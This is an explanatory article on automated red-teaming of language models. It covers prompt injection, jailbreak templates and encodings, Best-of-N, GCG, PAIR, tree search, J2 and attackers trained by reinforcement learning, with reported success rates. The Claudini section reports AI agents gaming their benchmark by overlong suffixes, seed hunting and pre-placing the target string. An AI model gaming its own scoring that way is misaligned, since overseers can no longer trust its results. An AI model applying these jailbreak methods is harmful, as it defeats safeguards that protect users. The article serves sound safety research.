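# Automated red-teaming of language models: trained attackers, fixed templates and random search

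## What automated red-teaming is and what its parts do

Red-teaming means attacking one's own system to find its weak points before someone hostile does. The name comes from military exercises in which a "red team" played the enemy, and computer security borrowed it long before anyone applied it to AI. Red-teaming a large language model (the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, which reads text and writes replies) means looking for inputs that make the model break its rules, such as by giving advice that its developer wants it to withhold or sending a user's private files to a stranger. In automated red-teaming, software searches for these inputs.

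People first did this work by hand, and developers still pay them to do it, but it is slow. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), in *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞*, described a bug bounty, a contest that pays people to find flaws, for a filter against dangerous biology questions. Testers spent 430 hours over more than seven weeks and found a severe flaw on one of the eight test questions and weaker ones on three more. Anthropic, which makes Claude, says its automated attacker Anvil has cut some searches from weeks to hours.

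Developers also want attacks in bulk, because they train their models on them. According to *GPT‑Red* (2026), OpenAI's announcement of an attacker model of the same name, human exercises cannot supply the volume or variety that this training needs. The number of places to attack also keeps growing. Many models now work as agents that browse the web, read email and run code, and MIT Technology Review's *Meet GPT-Red* (2026) points out that any text an agent comes across could in theory carry hostile instructions. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) says the company automates tests of its browser agent to find and patch exploits before criminals use them.

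Automated red-teaming also has a scientific motive. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) observes that manual testing examines models in depth but is hard to reproduce, while a fixed list of test prompts makes models easy to compare but can only find the failures it covers. Software that searches for new failures under a fixed budget might test models in depth and still make them easy to compare.

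### Target, attacker and judge

Every automated test has three parts. The target is the model under attack, together with any filters around it. The attacker is the program or model that produces the attack inputs. The judge is the person, rule or model that decides whether an attack worked. In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (Beutel, Xiao and colleagues, 2024), the attacker turns a goal *g* into a prompt *p*, the target produces a response *y* to *p*, and the judge scores *y*.

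Automation allows red-teaming at a scale that no team of people would attempt by hand. For example, *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) used an open-source toolkit, HackAgent, to run an attacker model against two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, with four families of attack and 7,826 harmful requests.

The judge is usually software as well, because no one wants to read all the replies. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026), a review of 76 red-teaming papers, identifies the common kinds of judge. The crudest looks for stock refusal phrases. Others are classifiers, which are models trained to label text as harmful or harmless, or general-purpose language models with written grading instructions. *A Red Teaming Framework for Large Language Models* (2026) uses several models that reach a verdict together. Any of these judges can be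 wrong, and an attacker that optimizes hard enough against a faulty judge may end up exploiting the fault.

The judge has to look for different things in different kinds of attack. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give a user help its developer wants it to refuse. Suppose a developer trains a model not to write school essays for pupils to hand in as their own. A pupil asks for a scene in a play where a character reads a fine essay aloud, and the model writes the scene, including the full essay. The user is the attacker, and the model has broken the developer's rule about content.

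In a prompt injection, someone plants text that makes the model disobey instructions of higher authority. For example, a user asks an assistant to summarise a web page. The page's owner has hidden a line in it addressed to AI readers, and the summary ends by urging the user to exercise daily. The user is, if anything, the victim. Beutel and colleagues trained attackers on harmless goals like this one, but the same technique would be dangerous if the hidden line asked the assistant to forward the user's passwords.

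The line between jailbreaking and prompt injection is blurry because users can inject prompts too. In *GPT-Red*, the technical paper behind OpenAI's announcement, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) call injection through a web page indirect prompt injection. They call it direct prompt injection when a user types something that overrides the developer's instructions. Both violate what they call the instruction hierarchy, in which the system's and developer's instructions outrank the user's, and the user's outrank any in a web page or a tool's output. Willison (2024), a programmer and blogger, complained that people keep saying "prompt injection" when they mean jailbreaking. The distinction is worth keeping because someone has to decide whether a text is harmful to judge a jailbreak, whereas a script can judge many injections by checking whether an email was sent or a file was deleted.

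### The attack loop

Attack methods look very different on the surface, but most of the ones that respond to their target share a skeleton. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, break it into four steps:

1. Propose: produce one or more candidate attacks.
2. Score: send them to the target and put a number on how close each came to success.
3. Select: keep the promising ones.
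4. Update: change the candidates, or the method that produces them, and go round again.

In the example of the pupil with the essay, an automated version might write twenty framings of the request, have a judge grade each reply from 1 to 10, keep the three highest-scoring framings, and write twenty variations on those. Human red-teamers go through the same loop in their heads. Automated methods differ in how they carry out the steps. To propose new prompts, one program makes random edits, another asks a language model for ideas, and another uses the target's weights to calculate which words to swap.

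An attack like this is adaptive, meaning it changes in response to the target's behaviour or the design of its defence. It can work even from a poor starting point. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* reports that US and UK government testers built a system that refines attacks automatically. The system turned a fairly weak jailbreak into an effective "universal" one, a single method that works across many different requests.

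In a static attack, someone chooses the prompts in advance, sends each one once and records the verdict, without using the target's responses to change later attempts. The prompts usually come from a dataset that worked on some earlier model, and Nasr and colleagues complain that many evaluations of defences only re-run such a dataset. A developer can train against a known list until almost nothing on it works, but this is little evidence that the model will resist other prompts. When Nasr and colleagues tried adaptive attacks on twelve published defences, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero, they achieved rates above 90% against most of them.

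### What the attacker can see

How well an attacker can score its candidates depends on what it sees of the target. Nasr and colleagues distinguish three levels of access.

An attacker with white-box access can see the model's architecture, weights (the numbers set by training) and internal states, and can compute gradients. A gradient shows how the output would change if each part of the input changed slightly, so the attacker can use it to estimate which edits should make a forbidden answer more likely. Gradient attacks need this level of access. The best known, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), builds a string of odd-looking text to append to a request. Developers have white-box access to their own models, and anyone has it to a model whose weights are public.

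At the middle level, the attacker can send inputs to the target but cannot look inside it. The attacker gets back the target's text and the probabilities that the target gave to possible next tokens (words or pieces of words). Suppose one attack leaves the target 99.9% likely to open with a refusal and another leaves it 95% likely. Someone reading the replies would almost always see two refusals. The probabilities show that the second attack came closer to succeeding, so a program that makes random changes to an attack can use them to choose which changes to keep.

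An attacker with text-only access, which is what an ordinary chatbot customer has, sees only the target's replies. Templates still work because they need no feedback. Search also works if a judge model grades the replies, so that the search can tell which changes help. Language models that write attacks work too, including trained ones, since training changes only the attacker's weights.

These levels of access overlap. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, separate direct attacks, built on the target itself, from transfer attacks, built on one system and then used on another. An attacker can therefore run a gradient method on a public model and try the results on a closed one, and Beutel and colleagues note that strings found this way have had some success against commercial models. GPT-Red falls between levels. It never sees the target's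 weights, but it often gets token probabilities and sometimes a full record of what the target did after reading the attack, which is more than most outsiders could get.

More access to a model does not guarantee a better attack. Text is made of separate tokens, so a gradient can point towards an edit that matches no actual word, and small changes of wording can shift a model's behaviour unpredictably. Nasr and colleagues found gradient attacks unreliable on language models, so they generally recommend methods that work directly on text.

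### Success rate and query budget

The standard measure of all this is the attack success rate, or ASR. In its simplest form it is the share of attacks that the judge counts as successful: if 40 attacks out of 100 work, the ASR is 40%. Chouldechova and colleagues set out the pieces formally. Let *P* be a harmful request, *τ(P)* the same request after the attack has rewritten it, *L* the target, and *J* a judge that returns 1 for success and 0 for failure. With one attack on each of *n* requests,

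ASR = (1/*n*) × the sum of *J*( *L*(*τ(P)*) ; *P* ) over all *n* requests.

The last *P* in the formula means that the judge compares the reply with the original request rather than its disguised version. If the target responds to the pupil's trick by writing a scene about a school play but no essay, it has not failed.

An attack success rate (ASR) means little without the query budget, the number of times the attacker may call the target. A template may get one query, while GCG in its standard form uses 256,000 (500 steps of 512 queries each) to produce a 20-token string. Many studies, including that of Wallace and colleagues, count a request as broken if any of several tries succeeds, so the rate cannot fall as the budget grows.

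There is no natural place to set a limit on an attacker's computing power. Nasr and colleagues assume the attacker has plenty, as security researchers usually do, because they want to know whether a defence works at all, not how much computation it takes to break. Some real systems are safe because breaking them would take more computation than anyone has, but this isn't true of a defence that can be broken in a day on a cluster of rented processors.

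### What the attacker keeps

The most ambitious attackers are trained by reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. Training changes the policy, a rule that assigns a probability to each possible action in a given situation. The learner takes an action and receives a number, the reward. An update then adjusts the policy to make well-rewarded actions more likely and poorly rewarded ones less likely, and the cycle repeats, often many thousands of times. For an attacker, the policy is a language model, the situation is a goal, the action is the attack that the model writes, and the reward comes from the judge. In the exercise example, Beutel and colleagues ask a second model whether the target's reply urges daily exercise and use the probability of "yes" as the reward. The aim of training is to maximize the attacker's average reward across all the goals, and nobody has to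 supply a working attack.

This makes it possible to put the main families of attacker on one scale, according to what each keeps from its past attempts.

A template attack puts a request in a fixed wrapper, such as a role-play framing or an encoding in another alphabet, and the template stays the same no matter how often it is used. Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested* (2026) describes open-source toolkits, including Microsoft's PyRIT and NVIDIA's Garak, that together offer hundreds of these transformations.

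A search attack builds up a pool of its most promising texts and generates new ones from them, but the program that generates them does not improve during the run.

A prompted attacker is a language model told to attack a target model and revise its attempts. Its earlier attempts and the target's replies stay in its context, the text it can read as it writes, so it can work out what went wrong and try something else. This transcript is lost when the session ends. Wallace and colleagues tested how much the transcript helps by giving one attacker model with frozen weights the same number of queries, either as independent attempts or in sequence with earlier results visible. The sequential attempts broke more of the test cases, and their lead tended to grow with the number of queries. Since the weights were identical, the gain came from letting the model see its own failures.

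Training changes an attacker's weights, so it retains what it learned from attacking one target on one goal when it moves on to the next. According to Beutel and colleagues, prompted attackers produce varied attacks that seldom work, while trained attackers succeed more often but tend to repeat nearly the same attack, a failure called mode collapse.

Real systems combine these methods. The search attack of Nasr and colleagues uses a language model to suggest mutations, and GPT-Red has trained weights but also tests and revises its attacks within a session. Still, a method's place on the scale roughly indicates how much computing power it needs. Running a template takes seconds, whereas OpenAI trained GPT-Red with as much computing power as some of its largest runs of post-training, the stage that turns a raw model into a finished product. Most people who test models cannot afford that much,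 so many published success rates come from methods that need little computing power.

A low attack success rate is hard to interpret, because the target may be robust or the attacker may be weak. OpenAI tested its older model GPT-5.1 with the automated attacker GPT-Red, in a copy of a contest that human red-teamers had also taken part in. The humans found working attacks in 13% of the scenarios and GPT-Red in 84%. The human result alone would have made GPT-5.1 look fairly robust. Raja Sekhar Rao Dheekonda of the security firm Dreadnode told Help Net Security that the agent running a test sometimes refuses to put the attack together, because its underlying model treats the tester's goal as a harmful request. Counting such a refusal as a failed attack makes the target look more robust than the test has shown.

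A successful attack shows that a hole exists, but a failed one shows only that this attacker, with this access and this budget, did not find one. Nasr and colleagues say that no experiment can prove a defence robust, and that the most researchers can do is try hard to break it and fail. A low success rate could therefore mean that the model is safe or that the attacker was weak. To tell which, one has to know what else the same attacker has broken.

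## How template attacks and search attacks work

### Templates and toolkits

People usually make a template from a prompt that has worked before, replacing the original request with a gap that any other request can fill. Some templates use role-play, like the pupil's stage play, and others put the request in Morse code, in Base64 (a standard way of turning data into letters and digits) or in a language that few people speak. A fixed prompt set is simpler because it is a list of finished requests with no gap to fill.

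*Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion, 2024) relays two explanations of why such tricks work. A prompt can put the model's training goals in conflict, since developers train it both to follow instructions and to refuse harmful ones. A prompt can also take a form that the model understands but that its safety training didn't cover. For example, a model that learned Base64 from web text, but was trained to refuse harmful requests only in plain English, may decode a harmful request written in Base64 and answer it.

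A less capable model can look safer. NVIDIA's *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner*, the guide to the company's free testing tool, compares an early GPT-3 variant with ChatGPT on encoded attacks. ChatGPT failed far more of them, probably because the older model could not read most of the codes.

Toolkits such as PyRIT and Garak run these tricks in bulk. *PyRIT* (Lopez Munoz, Minnich and colleagues, 2024) describes Microsoft's toolkit as a set of interchangeable parts. Datasets supply prompts and templates, converters encode or translate them, scorers grade the replies, and an "orchestrator" joins the parts into an attack. Microsoft's red team had used PyRIT in more than 100 operations by 2024. Garak works like a network security scanner. In the original paper, *garak* (Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues, 2024), each "probe" looks for one kind of weakness and may send thousands of prompts, while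 "detectors" check the replies. Garak now has more than 190 probes and by default collects five replies to each prompt, because a prompt that fails once may work the next time. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), an account of Microsoft's experience, notes that testing at scale helps a team estimate how likely a given failure is.

Templates need no feedback from the target, so they use few resources and are easy to repeat. A developer can run the same list on every new version of a model and immediately see whether an attack that used to fail now works. Since 2025, AI agents have begun to choose and combine templates. Help Net Security describes an agent that turned a single operator's plain-English goals into 674 attacks in about three hours.

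Unfortunately, a developer can remove a template's effect with little effort. The developer runs the list of templates, collects the prompts that worked, pairs each with a refusal and trains the model on the pairs. Because a template's wording never changes, the model can learn to recognise the wording without learning anything about the harm behind it. Derczynski and colleagues complain that defenders have a strong incentive to seek high scores against known attacks without worrying whether the improvement generalises. They concede that many of garak's probes follow a set plan, which makes an audit brittle. They added a probe in which a trained model writes new attacks in response to the target.

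How often templates succeed also varies widely from model to model. Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, tested the ten most successful templates from a website where people shared jailbreaks. On average, these succeeded on 56% of test requests to Vicuna, an open model trained partly on ChatGPT's outputs, 20% to GPT-3.5, 3% to GPT-4 and none to Meta's Llama-2. Within a few months, Andriushchenko and colleagues used a search to break Llama-2 on all 50 of their test requests, so someone who had tested it only with the templates might have wrongly concluded that it was safe.

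### Best-of-N sampling

*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) introduced the simplest search attack, Best-of-N. A program makes small random changes to the spelling and capitalisation of a request, sends it to the target, and has a judge grade the reply. If the reply is harmless, the program makes a fresh set of random changes to the original request. It stops at the first success or after *N* tries. The attack needs only the target's replies, and it doesn't use failed attempts to guide later ones.

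Hughes and colleagues tried this on 159 requests from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests, with up to 10,000 tries each. They checked every apparent success by hand. The attack succeeded on 89% of the requests with GPT-4o and 78% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both leading models at the time. Sending each request to Claude once, unaltered, had worked 0.6% of the time. With Claude, 100 tries were enough for 41% of the requests. A 100-try run on GPT-4o cost $9 and succeeded on half the requests.

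Attacks that add random typos work partly because models choose their words partly at random, so any request repeated many times may sometimes succeed by chance. But over 500 tries, the altered requests succeeded at least three times as often as exact repeats. Hughes and colleagues think the changes help mainly by making the replies more varied, whatever the particular changes are. When they sent a successful prompt again, it worked only about 20% of the time.

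They also found a regularity that would be very useful to a developer if it held. The success rate seemed to follow a power law in the number of tries:

−log(ASR) = *a* × *N*^(−*b*)

Here *a* reflects how well the model resists a single try, and *b* how quickly that resistance falls with more tries. With natural logarithms, the two figures for Claude give a −log(ASR) of 0.89 at 100 tries and 0.25 at 10,000. It fell by a factor of about 3.6 while *N* rose by a factor of 100, so a rough estimate of *b* is 0.28. On that curve, 100,000 tries would succeed on about 88% of the requests. Hughes and colleagues tested such forecasts by fitting the curve to the first 1,000 tries and predicting the result at 10,000. For text, the predictions were off by 4.4 percentage points on average.

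*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) argues that the power law is only an approximation. Some requests are much harder to break than others, and only the hardest are left after thousands of tries, so the shape of the curve depends on how many very hard requests there are. An exact power law requires many of them. Biroli tested five small open models and found that the difficulty of requests followed something closer to a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, which has fewer extreme cases. The exponent then rises slowly as *N* grows, so a forecast with a fixed exponent is too low. Hughes and colleagues had already seen a hint of this, since their forecasts were consistently too low for the models with the highest final success rates. Biroli's alternative to the power law has five parameters. It predicted results at 10,000 altered versions of each request after being fitted to at most 100. Most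 of these experiments added noise to the model's internal representation of the text, which an outsider cannot do, but a check with altered characters gave the same pattern.

Best-of-N also requires the tries to differ. In *Depth, Not Breadth*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) report that they initially made a hundred identical tries by mistake. They had combined repeated sampling with a fixed encoding, so every prompt for a given request was the same, and had set the target to give its most likely reply each time. They fixed the setting, ran everything again, and now recommend counting how many different replies each batch contains.

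Their corrected results show that the search's success depends heavily on what it repeats. They attacked three open models behind a defence that has the target assess each request before answering it. A hundred tries with random spelling succeeded on at most 3% of the requests, and sending the encoding once succeeded on at most 4.7%. Sending the encoding a hundred times succeeded on 67%, 22% and 15% on the three models. Testing the template and the search separately would have made the defence look sound. These totals include weak successes, and counting only replies with specific, usable detail lowers them to 24%, 8% and 1%.

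### Hill climbing and how it gets stuck

Best-of-N goes back to the original request after every failure. A hill-climbing search changes its best attempt so far, so it needs a score that ranks failed attempts by how close they came to succeeding.

A toy example shows the strength and the weakness of random search. Suppose an attack is a string of three letters, each A or B. It scores two points for every A, except that BBB scores 10. The program changes one letter at random and keeps the change if the score rises.

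Suppose the program starts at BAA, which scores 4. It tries BBA and then BAB, which both score 2, and returns to BAA each time. It then tries AAA, which scores 6, and keeps it. Every single-letter change from AAA lowers the score to 4, so the program never leaves. The best string is three changes away, but the first two would lower the score. AAA is a local optimum, meaning that it scores higher than all its neighbours but isn't the best string overall.

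The usual remedy is to restart the search from another string. A run that starts at BBB already has the highest score. From a string with two Bs, one of the three possible changes leads to BBB and the other two lead towards AAA. All other starts end at AAA. If the program picks its start at random from the eight strings, its chance of reaching BBB is 1/8 + (3/8 × 1/3), or one in four, so a tester who made only one run would probably report a maximum score of 6. Ten runs from random starts have a 94% chance of reaching BBB at least once.

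The program could try every string if there were only eight, but Llama-2's vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens allows more than 10^112 different strings of 25 tokens, which is too many to try.

### Random and genetic search

Andriushchenko and colleagues used this method on real models. They put a harmful request into a hand-written template and added a suffix of 25 tokens. At each step, the program changed a few neighbouring tokens and kept the change if it made the target more likely to begin its reply with an agreeable word. In theory, a model that has started to comply will usually continue. The program needs the target's token probabilities but not its weights. It could take up to 10,000 steps and restart up to ten times, although one start was usually enough.

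The suffix search worked much better from a good starting point. Against the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama-2, the template alone succeeded on none of the 50 requests, and adding a search from scratch raised the success rate to half. Starting the search for harder requests from suffixes that had worked on easier ones raised it to 100%. Against GPT-4o, the standard template failed on every request, and adding a search barely helped. A template rewritten for GPT-4o succeeded on 72% of the requests by itself, and on 100% when combined with a search that started from suffixes taken from easier requests.

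They also used random search to win a 2024 contest to find secret trigger strings that the organisers had planted in five models. The full vocabulary was too large to search, so they compared the models' weights and kept only the tokens whose internal representations had shifted suspiciously during training. This left between 33 and 62 tokens for four of the five models.

Genetic search keeps a population of attacks. The program scores them all, copies the best few unchanged into the next generation, and fills the remaining places by crossover (splicing two parents together) and mutation (small random changes). Crossover offers another way out of a local optimum. In the toy example, ABB and BBA score only 2 each, but joining the first letter of BBA to the last two of ABB makes BBB. This works only if both parents stay in the population long enough to be paired, and a strict selection rule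 would have discarded them in favour of AAA.

*Open Sesame! Universal Black Box Jailbreaking of Large Language Models* (2023) used this method to evolve a single suffix that would work on many requests. *AutoDAN* (2023) instead started from existing jailbreaks and swapped whole sentences between them, so that its attacks still read as ordinary prose. These searches take a moderate amount of computation. *CRaFT* (2026) ran AutoDAN for comparison, with 16 prompts for 100 generations, or about 1,600 evaluations for each request. Researchers are still developing the approach. *GAS-Leak-LLM* (2026) applies it to suffixes again and reviews GeneShift, a method that evolves the scenario around a request.

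### Gradient-guided search

Random search finds out whether a change helps only by trying it. GCG uses the target's weights to guess beforehand. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, gave it nearly the same goal as the suffix search above: make the target likely to open its reply by agreeing to the request. Each step goes as follows:

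1. Compute the gradient, which estimates how much each possible token swap would help.
2. At each of the 20 positions in the suffix, list the 256 most promising replacements.
3. Pick 512 swaps at random from these lists and measure the true effect of each.
4. Make the best of the 512 and begin again.

Over 500 steps, this adds up to GCG's 256,000 evaluations. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are 640,000 possible single swaps at every step, so testing them all would take 320 million evaluations over the same run. The gradient's estimates are too crude to trust alone, so GCG uses them only to list candidate swaps.

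Small choices in the design of such a search can greatly affect its success rate. An older method, AutoPrompt, differs from GCG in that it picks one position in advance at each step and considers swaps only there. Zou and colleagues gave both methods the same number of evaluations and asked them to make Vicuna produce exact harmful sentences. AutoPrompt succeeded with 25% of the sentences and GCG with 88%. Testing with AutoPrompt alone would have made Vicuna seem much harder to control than it was.

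GCG can also build one suffix for many requests by summing their gradients. Zou and colleagues optimised a suffix on 25 harmful requests, and it then worked on 98% of new requests to Vicuna and 84% of those to Llama-2.

### Search led by a prompted attacker

GCG's suffixes are mostly gibberish, so a filter for improbable text can catch them. Prompted attackers write fluent prose instead. An early method of this kind, Chao and colleagues' Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement (PAIR), gives an attacker model a goal, a persuasion strategy such as role-play or an appeal to authority, and a few examples. The attacker writes a prompt, the target replies and a judge grades the reply. If the attack fails, the attacker sees the prompt, reply and grade, then tries again.

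Chao and colleagues ran 30 such conversations per request, with at most three attempts in each, for a maximum of 90 queries. They found that many short conversations generally worked better than a few long ones. Like random restarts, this keeps the attacker from using all its queries on one bad idea. PAIR succeeded on 88% of the requests against Vicuna, with about ten queries per success, and on 48% against GPT-4. It succeeded on 4% against Llama-2 and none against Claude 2.

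Tree of Attacks with Pruning (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) adds selection to PAIR. The attacker writes several variations of each promising prompt, and an evaluator model discards those that look unlikely to work. The program sends the rest to the target, has the replies scored, and keeps the highest-scoring prompts for the next round. Against GPT-4, this raised the success rate from PAIR's 60% to 90% and reduced the average number of queries per request from 38 to 29.

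Mehrotra and colleagues also tested their method on GPT-4 Turbo with each part removed in turn. The full method jailbroke the model on 84% of requests. This fell to 48% when the attacker wrote only one variation at a time. Without pruning, the rate stayed within 12 points of the full method's, but the attack needed nearly twice as many queries.

A model may refuse to act as the attacker. Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and tests models, addressed this with a method called J2, for "jailbreaking to jailbreak". A person first jailbreaks a model so that it will attack others. The model then works through a list of red-teaming strategies, using its earlier failures to improve later attempts. As the attacker, Claude 3.5 Sonnet got GPT-4o to comply with 93% of HarmBench requests, and Gemini 1.5 Pro got it to comply with 91%. A jailbroken model can even attack an ordinary copy of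 itself. Once a person has jailbroken the attacker, they no longer have to find a separate trick for each harmful request.

The methods differ by orders of magnitude in the number of queries they need. The table gives published settings for a single request.

| Attack | What the attacker must see | Queries to the target |
|---|---|---|
| Template | Nothing | 1 per template |
| Best-of-N | Replies | Up to 10,000 |
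| Random suffix search | Token probabilities | Up to 10,000 per start |
| Genetic search over whole prompts | Token probabilities | About 1,600 |
| GCG | Gradients | 256,000 |
| PAIR | Replies | At most 90 |
| Tree of Attacks with Pruning | Replies | About 29 on average (GPT-4) |

These counts make the prompted attackers look slightly more efficient than they are, because they leave out the computation that the attacker and evaluator models use. A company that limits how often a customer can query its model would still stop GCG long before it stopped PAIR.

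The success rates in this table's 2023 and 2024 sources were measured on models that developers have since replaced, so they are weak evidence of how a current model would fare. The methods have lasted better. PyRIT includes PAIR, tree search and GCG, garak has a tree-search probe, and in 2026 the agent that Help Net Security described used a newer related method, Graph of Attacks with Pruning.

### Claudini: agents that improve the search

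More than 30 methods build on GCG, each refining it in its own way. *Claudini* (2026) tested whether AI agents could write a better one. In most of the experiments, the agent was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, working through the coding tool Claude Code. It wrote search algorithms that produced the attack strings, rather than writing the strings itself.

The researchers gave the agent the code and results of 33 earlier methods, and a script that scored any new method under a fixed computing budget. The agent read the results, proposed a variant, wrote the code, ran the test and used the outcome to plan the next variant. It did this about a hundred times, with little or no human help. The researchers then tested the algorithms on targets the agent had not seen.

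One target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open OpenAI model that reads a message and labels it safe or unsafe. An attack succeeded if the model labelled a harmful request as safe. On 40 new requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the best earlier method succeeded 48% of the time. Two separate runs of the agent produced algorithms that reached 75% and 80%. The older methods had scored better on the one request used for development but did worse on the new ones because they had overfitted to that request.

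In another experiment, the agent developed algorithms that forced three small models to output random strings of tokens, a task with no connection to harm. The researchers then used the best algorithm on Meta-SecAlign-70B, which Meta had trained specifically to resist prompt injection. Text planted in the model's input had to make it print one fixed word instead of doing what the user asked. The agent's algorithm worked in all 50 cases. The best earlier method succeeded 82% of the time, even after a standard tuning program had adjusted its settings.

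Most of the gains came from combining parts of earlier methods and adjusting their settings. The few new ideas were mainly ways to escape local optima, such as scrambling a few tokens when a run stopped improving. Earlier human work was essential. When Opus 4.6 started with only GCG and internet access, the error it was trying to reduce ended at 2.12, compared with 0.12 when it had the full library.

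The agents also found ways to raise their scores without improving the attack. Once Claude ran out of real improvements on the safeguard model, it lengthened the suffix beyond the limit and searched for lucky random seeds. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, in the same role, exploited the fact that an algorithm could start with the target string already in the suffix, because the suffix was longer than that string. This produced excellent scores, but the attack worked poorly on Meta-SecAlign. Any automated attacker can raise its score in such ways, and only tests on fresh targets will reveal it.

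*Claudini* argues that a defence should survive this kind of automated research before anyone trusts it. That seems right for defences whose weights are available, but the algorithms need gradients, so an outsider could not run them directly on a closed model. The result reflects badly on the older methods. The researchers ran all 33 of them against the safeguard model, and none succeeded even half the time, while the agent reached 80% largely by rearranging the same ideas.

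### How the attacks themselves break

All these methods are delicate, and a change that has nothing to do with safety can ruin them.

Many of these attacks depend on exact tokens. A search may find a sequence of tokens that works, but an ordinary user has to send text, which the target may split into a different sequence from the one the search tested. Even so, tidying up the input may not defeat such attacks. When Zhang and colleagues standardised capitals, spaces and special characters in Best-of-N's variants, no two variants became identical, because these changes do not unscramble letters.

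These attacks also depend on settings. Andriushchenko and colleagues sent GPT-4 Turbo the same query 1,000 times with all adjustable randomness turned off, and the token probabilities still varied. A hill-climbing program that relies on these probabilities will sometimes keep a bad change or reject a good one. Two earlier attacks used an option in OpenAI's interface that let users adjust token probabilities. Both stopped working when OpenAI changed the option, though the models were no better at refusing. Zhang and colleagues found that turning off the target's random sampling made repeated tries much less effective against the defence in which the target checks its own input. With sampling on, each retry was another chance for the check to fail.

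An attack that works on one model may fail on another. Zou and colleagues tried several suffixes on each request and counted a success if any of them worked. They succeeded on 87% of requests with GPT-3.5 and 2% with Claude 2. They suspected that this was partly because they had built the suffixes on Vicuna, which had learned from ChatGPT's outputs. Running the search for longer sometimes made transfer worse, because the suffix fit the source model too closely. Attacks in plain prose generally transfer better, but not to every model. Of the PAIR prompts that had worked on GPT-4, 71% also worked on Vicuna and 2% on Llama-2. Results can differ just as much between models from the same company. Suffixes that Andriushchenko and colleagues built on GPT-4 worked on every request with Claude 3 Sonnet and on none with Claude 3 Opus.

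An attack's success can also depend on which kinds of prompt the target has learned to refuse. The Center for AI Safety trained a model called R2D2 to refuse requests with GCG suffixes attached, and GCG then succeeded only 6% of the time. Andriushchenko and colleagues' usual template succeeded only 12% of the time, even with a suffix search. They then used a prompt that included an example of the behaviour they wanted, and aimed for a different opening word in the model's reply. This prompt succeeded on 90% of the requests by itself and on all of them with the search.

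The same dependence can affect the scoring. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) followed GCG's practice of counting an attack as successful if the reply contained none of about thirty stock phrases, mostly apologies and disclaimers. This rule counts a refusal that uses none of these phrases as a successful attack, and it misses attacks where the model apologises before giving full instructions. The list also includes "Hello!", so a reply that greets the user and then complies is scored as a refusal.

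## How an attacker is trained by reinforcement learning

### The first trained attackers

Most research on trained attackers builds on *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, by Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022). They attacked a chatbot made from Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters, and used a smaller classifier to judge whether its replies were offensive. The attacker was also Gopher. Before training it as an attacker, they had it continue a list of questions to ask someone. It wrote half a million questions, and 3.7% of them drew an offensive reply.

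"Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models" (Perez et al., 2022) describes an attacker trained by reinforcement learning to ask a chatbot questions. The reward rose with a classifier's confidence that the chatbot's reply was offensive. In the most aggressive version, over 40% of the questions drew an offensive reply. But 78% of those questions contained the word "invisible", because training had reinforced a successful question about what the chatbot would do if it were invisible. Later researchers have mostly tried to keep the high success rate without the repetition.

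### What the attacker optimises

The attacker's state is everything it reads before it acts, such as the goal and the conversation so far. Its action can be a whole prompt, as in the Gopher experiment, or one message in a longer conversation. Some attackers only choose a rewriting operation from a list, such as translating the request or putting it in a story, and another program applies it. An attacker learns faster with a short list, but it can't discover techniques that aren't on the list.

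If the judge's score were the only thing that counted, the attacker might drift into gibberish that happened to score well. Researchers therefore usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the model that the attacker started as. Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, write the standard objective roughly as follows:

maximise the average of *R*(*y*) − *β* × KL(*π*, *π*ref)

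Here *R*(*y*) is the judge's score for the target's reply *y*, *π* is the attacker being trained, *π*ref is the starting model, and *β* sets the size of the penalty. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(*π*(*x*)/*π*ref(*x*)) over the attacks *x* that the attacker writes. An attack that training has made ten times as likely contributes log 10, or about 2.3. With *β* at 0.1, this subtracts 0.23 points from the reward, so the change is worthwhile only if the attack scores at least that much higher than the alternatives.

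### One update with numbers

Many recent attackers learn by Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024 for mathematical reasoning. The attacker writes several attacks on the same goal, and the algorithm compares their rewards. Each attack gets an advantage:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose the attacker makes four attempts to get a chatbot to urge daily exercise, and only one works. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.433. The successful attempt gets an advantage of 0.75/0.433, or about 1.73, and each failure gets −0.25/0.433, or about −0.58. Other results would give these advantages:

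| Successes out of four | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 2 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 3 | 0.58 | −1.73 |
| 4 | 0 | – |

The update then makes every token in the successful attack more likely and every token in the failed attacks less likely, in proportion to the advantage. The algorithm has no way to identify which words made the attack work, so it gives them all the same credit.

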